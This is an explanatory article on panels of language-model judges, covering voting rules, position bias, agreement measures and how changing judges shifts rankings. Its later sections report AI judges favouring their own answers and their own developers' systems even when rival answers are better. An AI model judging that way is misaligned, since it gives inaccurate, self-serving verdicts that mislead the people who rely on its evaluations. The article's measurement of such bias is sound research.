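# How panel composition shifts the verdicts of language-model judges

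## What is a panel of language-model judges and how does it reach a verdict?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers to whatever a user asks. To find out which of several models, the candidates, answers best, people often use another language model, the judge, to grade their answers. A panel is a set of two or more judges whose separate judgments the organiser of a test combines into one verdict, which may be on a single answer or may rank the candidates over many questions. A panel's composition is the list of models on it, not the number of models or the way the organiser combines their votes.

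People began using language models as judges because much of what these models write has no answer key. A script can check a multiple-choice answer or a number, but not a page of clinical reasoning. Vossler, Xia and colleagues point out in *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) that a consensus of several human experts, the usual gold standard, is often too expensive. A single model judge is cheap but has its own biases. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed pooling judges from different developers in the hope that their biases would cancel. Whether the biases cancel depends on which models are on the panel.

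### Forms of judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a language model as a judge. In single-answer scoring, the judge receives a question and one answer and gives the answer a score, say from 1 to 10. In reference-based scoring, it also receives a correct answer to compare with the one it is scoring. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

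One reason to score answers individually rather than compare them in pairs is that it takes fewer judgments. Nine candidates make 36 pairs, so comparing every pair on 500 questions takes 18,000 judgments from each judge, while scoring every answer once takes 4,500. However, Zheng and colleagues expected individual scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge changes. Giving the judge a reference answer helps where it is likely to make mistakes on its own. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve each problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

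Panels are most visible in public leaderboards. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by how faithful their long answers are to a supplied document. Three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, mark every answer. Other benchmarks use panels for the open-ended part of a test. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests understanding of industrial machines, sends its free-form answers to three judges.

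Developers also use judgments to train models. A judge can supply the reward that a model learns to increase, or pick the best of several answers. A panel can filter data by keeping only the items that most of its members affirm, an arrangement that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines. The judges' biases then carry over into whatever someone builds from the data. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three had a length bias and the fourth, Skywork, did not. A developer who collects training data with one of those three will presumably get a model that writes longer answers.

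### Pooling rules

Most panels use one of four rules to reach a verdict. The mean rule averages the judges' scores, and the median rule takes the middle score. Under majority voting, each judge votes for a candidate or a label such as "correct", and the option with more than half the votes wins. A unanimity rule gives a verdict only when every judge agrees.

Suppose three judges score candidate A 10, 6 and 6, and candidate B 7, 7 and 7. A has the higher mean, but B has the higher median and wins a majority vote. Replacing the first judge with one that scores A 7 and B 8 gives B the higher mean as well.

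| Panel | Scores for A | Scores for B | Mean | Median | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 7 | A (7.33 to 7) | B (7 to 6) | B (2 to 1) | No verdict |
| First judge replaced | 7, 6, 6 | 8, 7, 7 | B (7.33 to 6.33) | B (7 to 6) | B (3 to 0) | B |

Only the first judge differs between the two rows; the other two judges and both candidates are the same. Under the mean, the winner changes because the original first judge's three-point gap outweighed the other two judges' one-point gaps in the opposite direction. Under the median and the majority, the winner stays the same because these rules ignore the size of that gap. But a different change of judge can change their result too. If the original first judge returns and the second is replaced with one that gives A 8 and B 7, A wins under all three rules.

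The median and the majority vote can also produce different verdicts. If three judges respectively give A 5, 7 and 9 and give B 6, 8 and 1, two of them prefer B, but A has the higher median, 7 to 6.

The form of the scores often determines how a panel combines them. Verga and colleagues averaged the scores when their judges used a five-point scale, because three judges often produced no clear majority. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' scores, but switches to the mean when it has to leave out a judge from the same company as the candidate, since two scores have no middle value. For scores of 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. The DLawBench researchers also calculated how 168,383 scores from full panels would have changed if they had used the mean. On the two parts of the test that call for the most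 professional judgment, more than half the scores would have moved by over 0.05.

A single leaderboard can use more than one rule to combine its judges' verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues average the three judges' marks for accuracy, but disqualify an answer for failing to address the request only if all three judges agree that it does. The unanimity requirement deliberately makes disqualification rare. If one judge's objection were enough, the strictest judge would set the standard for disqualification.

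*RoPoLL* (2026) objects to plain averaging because its users had not examined what happens when a judge fails badly. One faulty judge can shift a mean as far as the ends of the scale allow. A majority vote still gives the sound judges' verdict if they agree and the faulty judges make up less than half the panel. Agreement among the sound judges matters a good deal on small panels. In the three-judge panel of the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the third judge has no influence when the other two agree and decides the verdict when they split.

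The number of grades on the scale also matters. Vossler and colleagues considered a judge that makes the same kinds of error at the same rates for every candidate and does better than chance. They proved that with two grades and unlimited questions, the judge's scores determine the true order of the candidates, even if the judge is often wrong. With three or more grades, the scores may fit more than one order, and adding more judges of this kind does not remove the ambiguity.

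### Position bias and judging in both orders

Pairwise comparison is prone to position bias, a judge's tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer three times out of four. The test was hard because the two answers were often nearly indistinguishable.

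Newer judges are more consistent on ordinary material, but their verdicts still sometimes change when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges from three companies re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On that website, a user puts a question to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The judges gave the same verdict in both orders in 78.5 to 89.4 percent of cases. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared answers containing advertisements, the average judge failed the swap test 31 percent of the time and the best one 24 percent.

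The direction of the bias varies from judge to judge, so a panel's bias depends on which judges are on it. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on a set of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 comparisons, choosing the second summary in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent answers on only 142 and leaned much less strongly toward the second summary. If all the judges on a panel lean toward the second answer, the majority will too, and more votes will not correct the bias.

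The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise call a tie. They also mention randomizing the order, which needs only one judgment per pair. The effect of order then evens out over many comparisons but can still change individual verdicts. When a judge picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, Han and Kim record a tie, but Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, record a win. For the nine candidates and 500 questions above, judging in both orders takes 36,000 judgments per judge, or 108,000 for a panel of three.

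Scoring answers one at a time does not fully avoid the problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), swapping the order of the criteria in judges' scoring instructions changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge matches a human, because two graders who both say "correct" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

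κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose an expert marks 80 of 100 answers correct. One judge also marks 80 correct and agrees with the expert on 80 of the 100 answers. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A second judge marks every answer correct. It also agrees with the expert on 80 answers, but its chance agreement is 0.80, so its kappa is zero.

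Real judges show the same effect. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three human experts on 75.3 percent of items and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9 percent, yet their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Kappa is also stricter than correlation. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point below the expert correlates perfectly with the expert but never gives the same score. Of the 54 judges screened in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 passed a demanding correlation test, and only 27 of those reached the top tier on kappa.

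Kappa depends on the labels available. Han and Kim kept only human votes that chose a side, while their order-swapped judges returned a tie on 12 to 22 percent of comparisons. Each tie counts as a disagreement with the human voter, which accounts for some of the low kappas in that study.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of candidate pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If voters rank four candidates W, X, Y, Z and a panel ranks them X, W, Y, Z, then five of the six pairs match and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With few candidates, tau moves in coarse steps, and swapping two near-equal neighbours lowers tau as much as swapping two neighbours of very different quality. Some studies also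 apply tau to individual answers. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare a panel's scores with those of human experts.

The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise verdicts into a ranking by giving each candidate a positive strength s. It sets the probability that i beats j at s_i / (s_i + s_j). If A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, A's strength is three times B's. If B beats C two times in three, B's strength is twice C's. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both results, so the model predicts that A would beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons, even if no judge has compared the two. When there are more data than strengths to fit, the procedure picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Han and Kim count a tie as half a win for each side. They also add half an artificial win in each direction to every observed pair, which keeps an undefeated candidate's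 strength finite.

The model assumes that candidates can be placed on a single scale, so its estimated strengths cannot show a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 percent of comparisons, the model gives all three the same strength.

### What a verdict has to match

Kappa and tau measure how closely verdicts match a reference, and studies use different references. The strictest is a verifiable answer. Tan and colleagues took 350 questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding whose answers a program can check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both answers came from the same model, their style gave judges little indication of which was right. Many strong judges of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

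When no program can check the answer, researchers use expert labels, which are informative but not exact. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judges marked whether answers to professional questions met each item on a checklist. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. With the experts, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 reached 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. A judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other has done about as well as this kind of test can show.

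Crowd preference, as on Chatbot Arena, is the cheapest standard and covers the widest range of questions, but each vote is one person's choice, usually made without checking the facts.

A judge can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Tan and colleagues argue that an answer should first follow the instructions, then be correct, and only then suit the reader's taste. They also argue that crowd voters facing a hard problem tend to reverse this order and choose answers that are longer or sound plausible. A judge that predicts well what people like will match these voters even if it can't solve the problem. In 2023 results, GPT-4 agreed with human graders, mostly graduate students, on 85 percent of the comparisons where neither side called a tie, while the graders agreed with one another on 81 percent, yet the same model accepted wrong mathematics in 14 of 20 trials.

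The gap also appears when two groups of people judge the same items. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three judges with a crowd majority and an expert majority, and all three agreed more with the crowd. In Han and Kim's study, two low-cost judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed more closely with Arena voters than two larger Anthropic models did. Han and Kim conclude that the cheaper judges' preferences are nearer to those of the voters, but do not claim that their verdicts are more often correct.

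Some panels are not checked against any outside standard. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, uses a majority of three judges to confirm contradictions in companies' privacy policies, and states that no one has checked the verdicts against human experts, so their precision is unknown. Agreement within the panel does not replace that check. The three judges in *FactoryBench* were unanimous on 87.5 percent of 6,617 answers, which is good evidence that they grade alike but weaker evidence that they grade correctly, because judges often make the same mistakes, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found.

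## How much do verdicts change when the judges change?

Researchers test how much a verdict depends on the choice of judges by keeping the candidates' answers fixed and changing the judge. Most of these experiments replace a single judge with another. This is the extreme case, because no other votes dilute the change. On a panel, the effect of the same replacement would depend on the other members and the voting rule.

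### Five judges on the same 4,000 comparisons

Han and Kim preregistered their study of Chatbot Arena, fixing the hypotheses, the prompt and the analysis before collecting the verdicts they reported. The study used 4,000 comparisons among nine systems, with about 120 comparisons for each of 33 pairs of systems and one user's vote on each comparison. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google.

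Han and Kim found a median kappa of 0.22 between judges and voters, which fit their prediction of a value below 0.6. They had also predicted a median tau above 0.8 with the voters' ranking, but it was 0.67, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. They based both predictions on earlier work suggesting that judges disagree with people on many single items yet rank systems much as people do.

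| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs of systems in the opposite order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

Luna reversed 15 of the 36 pairs, and a random ordering would reverse 18 on average. Luna's ranking therefore gave almost no information about what the voters preferred, while Haiku's nearly matched the voters' ranking.

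The majority vote of all five judges did worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone, but better than the five judges' mean tau of 0.66. So the panel was useful only to a tester who could not tell which judges matched the voters. Three of the five judges came from one company, so this result does not show how a more balanced panel would do.

Low agreement on single comparisons extends beyond these five models. When Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) pooled 17 judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, the majority disagreed with the human label 34 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from noise in the single votes.

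Han and Kim also simulated judges with the same tie rates and rates of agreement with voters as the real ones, but whose disagreements were random. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. With only nine systems, the rankings alone therefore cannot show whether a judge favors particular systems or disagrees with voters at random.

### Which providers each judge favoured

Han and Kim looked for such leanings directly in the comparisons where exactly one system came from a given provider. They compared that system's average score from the judge with its average from the voters, counting a tie as half a win. The table below gives the difference in percentage points, so +10 means the provider's systems scored ten points higher with the judge than with the voters. The last column compares the judge's own provider with the average of the other four.

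| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own provider minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | +19.3 |

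Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own providers' systems, while Haiku disfavoured its own provider's. Luna showed no clear preference for or against OpenAI but favoured Anthropic more strongly than any other judge favoured any provider. All five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than the voters did.

A judge can produce these numbers without favouring any company. If it shares the voters' taste but chooses more consistently, it will give strong systems even more wins than the voters did, and weak systems even fewer. The voters put Google and OpenAI systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the last three, so such a judge would appear to favour Google and OpenAI over Anthropic. Haiku and Flash-Lite fit this pattern well. Haiku's lean toward Google is nearly as large as Flash-Lite's, so being a Google model may explain little of Flash-Lite's score. The pattern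 probably also helps explain why both judges have such high taus, since their leanings widen the gaps in the voters' ranking without changing its order much.

Greater consistency cannot explain why Opus, Sonnet and Luna raised the systems that voters had ranked last. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. This doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, though they did not test this.

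### What agreement between two providers' judges is worth

Testers without human votes often check a result by repeating the test with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tried this check with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, on the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. They measured how often a judge found a significant winner (coverage) and how often that winner matched the voters' (precision). For two judges together, they counted a result only if both found the same significant winner.

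| Source of the conclusion | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |

Average precision rose from 0.80 for single judges to 0.90 for agreeing pairs. The whole gain came from pairings with Luna, where requiring a second judge to agree removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions. However, those pairings reached no conclusion on 15 of the 23 comparisons. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not improve precision, because each got only one comparison wrong and it was the same one.

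So agreement worked as a filter when one judge was bad, but it didn't improve the results when both were good. A tester can't tell from an agreed conclusion which case applies. Frequent disagreement is a sign that at least one of the two judges often disagrees with the voters, but it doesn't identify which.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge did not solve the problem either, because a larger sample does not change which answer it tends to prefer. Of 23 pairs where the voters had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner on 22 with only 25 verdicts per pair. Opus failed to do so on 8 pairs, Sonnet on 6 and Luna on 16, at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

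The result on agreement depends heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering. Haiku also ran without reasoning and matched the voters well, so turning reasoning off does not make every judge perform badly. But Luna may need reasoning more than Haiku does, and if Luna had performed better, a second judge would have had much less to filter out. Han and Kim had also registered a sixth judge, an open-weight model from a fourth organisation. They dropped it after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, because they had not opened the extra hosting account it needed. The reason seems innocent, but dropping the model left the cross-provider tests with three judges instead of the planned four.

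### Changing the judge or running it again

Some of the difference between two judges might be noise, because the same judge can give different verdicts when run twice on the same material. Han and Kim ran judges three times on the same 500 comparisons. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every comparison, and Luna did so on 81 percent.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured both kinds of change on the same answers. The four judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ayyagari pinned each judge to a single model version and set its temperature, which controls random variation in its output, to zero. Each judge then evaluated ten candidates' answers up to ten times. Two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, rank candidates by how often a judge prefers their answers to a fixed reference model's.

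Even under these settings, Gemini's verdicts differed between two runs on 4.9 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and Haiku's on 0.13 percent. Most of these differences evened out over 500 prompts. Two rankings from the same judge had an average tau between 0.90 and 0.98, depending on the judge, while rankings from two different judges had taus between 0.42 and 0.87. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so two rankings with a tau of 0.90 order about 2 pairs differently, and two with a tau of 0.42 order about 13 differently. Variation between runs therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between the most divergent judges.

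With ten candidates, the lowest correlation, between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A length limit also cut off about 13 percent of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how harshly they treat unfinished answers.

Judges agreed much more closely on AlpacaEval, where this hardly happened, with taus of 0.87 to 0.96 between them. Sonnet 4.6 did not complete that benchmark, but the contrast remains without it. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 had a tau of 0.64 on Arena-Hard and 0.96 on AlpacaEval. The effect of changing the judge evidently depends a good deal on the test's questions and answers.

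Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings expected in advance, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Ten held under the looser standard that each judge favour the expected winner in most runs. In one of the failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3-235B, and the three Claude judges all preferred the Qwen model. If Gemini favours its own answers, that would explain this result, but the unfinished answers might also explain it.

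Many of the reversals involve candidates that the benchmark could not separate. On Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine pairs of neighbours could not be reliably ordered, mainly because 500 prompts are too few. A judge with no random variation would have left the same six unresolved.

Absolute scores also changed. On MT-Bench, where judges score each answer from 1 to 10, Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 7.64 and Gemini gave 9.58. If a three-judge panel that averages scores replaced Sonnet with Gemini, its average score would rise by about 0.65 points for the same answers. Scores from before and after such a replacement are not comparable, even if the ranking stays the same.

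### Upgrading a judge

The most common reason to change a judge is that its developer has released a newer version. In Ayyagari's data, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed about 5 of the 45 pairs on Arena-Hard, giving a tau of 0.78.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) examined whether upgrades make judges more accurate. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They tested each upgrade on three sets of pairwise comparisons with human labels. Only two of the 18 tests showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and both involved the move from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, that move raised accuracy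 from 46 to 62 percent. No new MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on any set.

No judge was best on every dataset. When Yang and colleagues added two models from other developers and a fourth dataset, GLM-5.1 came first on two datasets, and MiniMax-M2.7 and mimo-v2-pro each came first on one. On PandaLM, one of the pairwise datasets, the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly below the smallest.

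The audit did not measure rankings, and an upgrade can move particular candidates up or down even if accuracy stays the same. Two judges that are each right on 80 percent of pairwise items can disagree on as many as 40 percent of them, if they never err on the same item.

### Rankings that held

Changing the judge sometimes makes little difference. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether models that take in text, images and sound can pick out the right person from a set of profiles and answer a question about them, or decline if the person is missing. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. Regrading them with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with GPT-5.6-sol barely changed the overall ranking of 11 models, and the same model ranked first each time. The new rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with the original. Spearman correlation measures rank agreement and usually runs somewhat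 higher than tau.

Part of that stability came from using a keyword search instead of a judge to score the questions about missing people, so half of what went into the ranking could not change. On the questions a judge graded, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.66. For comparison, the Opus and Sonnet judges in Han and Kim's study had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the voters and a tau of 0.67.

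*ProactBench* (2026) tests whether assistants offer useful help that the user has not asked for. Three judges scored the same answers from seven models on 50 dialogues, and the top-ranked model depended on the judge. GPT-5.4 ranked GPT-5.5 first, ahead of Qwen3.5-397B by 69.2 to 62.1. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the Qwen model first by 64.6 to 63.7, and so did Kimi K2.6, by 64.6 to 59.8.

One part of the test, called Recovery, measures what an assistant adds after finishing the user's task. GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges, leading the runner-up by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. GPT-5.4 comes from the same family as the winner and may have inflated the lead, but GPT-5.5 still won under Kimi, where the lead was four-fifths smaller. A five-point margin on 50 dialogues is not very secure, however.

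### When one seat decides the verdict

The same contrast between close and lopsided contests appears on panels, and it follows from how majority voting works. When three judges decide by majority and none may call a tie, replacing one judge changes the verdict on an item only if the other two disagree on it and the new judge votes differently from the old one.

When a three-judge panel decides by majority, replacing one judge can change a verdict only if the other two disagree. On the panel of the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, the Gemini and Claude judges disagreed on 22.1 percent of items, more than any other pair. Replacing the third judge, GPT-5.4, could therefore change at most 22.1 percent of the verdicts. If the new judge differed from GPT-5.4 on a fifth of the items, spread evenly, only about 4.4 percent of the verdicts would change. The real figure would probably be higher, because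 judges tend to disagree on the same difficult items.

The same rule applies to contests between candidates over many items. Suppose A and B compete on 100 items, and the first two judges both choose A on 65, both choose B on 15, and split on 20. A will win between 65 and 85 items whoever the third judge is. If the first two judges instead both choose A on 42 items, both choose B on 38, and split on 20, A will win between 42 and 62 items, so the third judge decides who wins the contest. In general, the third judge cannot change the winner if the other two both choose the same candidate on more than half the items.

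In the close contest, a third judge with no leaning would divide the 20 split items about evenly, and A would win 52 to 48. A judge that favours B's developer needs to give B only 13 of the 20 to reverse the result. A consistent leaning does more damage than erratic judging because it pushes the split items in one direction, while random errors mostly cancel out.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, proved a general rule for when replacing one judge can change a panel's verdict. A replacement changes the number of votes for an option by at most one. On a panel with an odd number of members, it can therefore alter a majority only when the original margin was a single vote, such as 4 to 3. On an even panel, the rule depends on how the organiser breaks ties. If six judges mark an answer and a tie counts as "incorrect", one replacement can change the verdict when three or four judges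 voted "correct", but not when two did. The idea comes from the study of elections, where the Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by how often their vote decides the outcome.

Shu had seven judges mark 3,241 computer programs as correct or incorrect, and 16.2 percent of the votes were 4 to 3. The majority was right on 62 percent of the programs with 4-to-3 votes, compared with 82 percent of all programs. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running part of the program's test suite. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on the programs with 4-to-3 votes and did not change on the others, for an overall gain of 1.8 points.

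Replacing one judge could thus have corrected at most 199 of the panel's 569 errors, because the other 370 were on votes with margins too wide for a single replacement to change the verdict. Removing a judge without replacing it can also raise accuracy, as six of the nine possible removals did on the nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

The ceiling applies only when a panel decides by majority vote and a single judge is replaced. If an organiser replaces two of three judges, the new pair can outvote the remaining judge on any item. The ceiling also doesn't apply to averaged scores, because replacing one of three judges can move the average by up to three points on a scale from 1 to 10.

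## Do models favour their own answers when they judge?

A judge that is also a candidate grades some of its own answers. It shows self-preference if it favours them more than their quality warrants. High scores alone do not establish this, because the answers may deserve them.

Suppose models A and B each judge 100 comparisons between one of their own answers and a rival's. A chooses its own answer 70 times and B does so 60 times, so A looks more biased. But suppose A's answers really were better in 70 of its comparisons, and B's in only 45. A then gave itself as many wins as it had earned, while B gave itself 15 too many. B's verdicts might break down like this:

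| | B chose its own answer | B chose the rival's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's answer was better | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| The rival's answer was better | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

B wrongly chose its own answer 20 times and wrongly chose the rival's 5 times, for a net gain of 15 wins. In general, let a be the share of comparisons that the judge's answers deserve to win, h the share of the remaining comparisons in which it still chooses its own answer, and m the share of its deserved wins that it gives to the rival. Then

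net overrating = (1 − a)h − am.

The two kinds of mistake can cancel out, so a judge with zero net overrating may still make many of both. Researchers therefore often report h by itself and call it harmful self-preference. For B, h is 20 out of 55, or 36 percent.

### Questions with right answers

The cleanest way to tell which answer should win is to use questions that a program can mark. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answer questions in mathematics (MATH-500), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). Each model then judged its own answers against those of the same seven opponents, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

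Models that answered more questions correctly chose their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on all three tests. They were also more accurate judges. When only one of the two answers to a MATH-500 question was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 96.6 percent of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified.

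That percentage is weaker evidence about the judge than it seems. A judge that always voted for itself would score 96 percent if its answer was right in 96 of every 100 such comparisons, which will often be the case when a strong model faces weak opponents. The harmful cases, where the judge is wrong and its opponent is right, are more informative. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time on MATH-500 and 73 percent of the time on MMLU. More accurate models tended to have higher rates of harmful self-preference, though the trend was weaker in programming. Because a strong model makes few mistakes, it can vote for most of them and still be right in nearly all its votes for itself.

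### Other judges and human experts as the yardstick

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to decide which answers were better when a program couldn't mark them, and called the panel's verdict the gold judgment. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

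This correction can reverse a conclusion. On open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3 percent of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0 percent. The panel gave Qwen 54.5 percent, so Qwen gave itself fewer wins than the panel did, even though it seems to favour itself slightly when its verdicts are compared only with Llama's.

Small models overrated themselves far more than large ones. When the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, it gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel gave it. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.1 points.

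The gold judgment is a panel's verdict, so it depends on which models are on the panel. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared it with human annotations on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel and the annotators agreed on 74 pairs, and the overall win rates from their judgments differed by three points. A difference of two or three points between a large model and the panel is therefore weak evidence of self-preference.

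When judges score answers individually, they may also score more generously than people do. If experts give every model an average of 6, and a judge gives its own answers 8.5 and everyone else's 8, its self-preference is 0.5 points, not the 2.5 points between its score for itself and the experts' score. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise earlier studies for assuming that people and models distribute their ratings alike. They use a statistical model that allows for the difference and takes expert ratings as the measure of quality, and they still find self-preference in some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

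### A control for weak judges

Knowing which answer was better still doesn't explain why the judge chose the worse one. If a judge picks at random and its own answers deserve to win 20 of 100 comparisons, it will choose them about 50 times and appear to overrate itself by 30 points, although it has no preference. Real judges are probably closest to guessing on the questions they answered wrongly, and researchers use those questions to measure harmful self-preference.

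Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) devised a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than the opponent's, substituted another model's answer that was also worse, and had the judge vote again. If the judge chooses the substitute as often as it chose its own answer, authorship has made no difference. In the example above, B wrongly chose its own answer in 20 of 55 comparisons. If it also chose the substitute in 18 of those 55, only 2 of the 20 mistakes would count as self-preference.

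Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen teams, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average it accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. The remainder was not statistically significant in about half the tests.

The reduction varied considerably between judges and tasks. The average is a mean of percentage reductions, and it includes many tests where the corrected effect was below zero, which counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent. For some judges, much more than a tenth of the original effect remained. The control removed 99 percent of the effect on MATH-500, 79 percent on AlpacaEval and 68 percent on a test of truthfulness.

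The table below shows which Qwen2.5 models were most likely to choose their own answer when it was worse. "Own" is the judge's average probability of making that choice. "Excess" is how far this exceeds its probability of choosing another model's bad answer, in percentage points.

| Qwen2.5 model | AlpacaEval: own | AlpacaEval: excess | MMLU: own | MMLU: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 | – | – |
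| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 | – | – |
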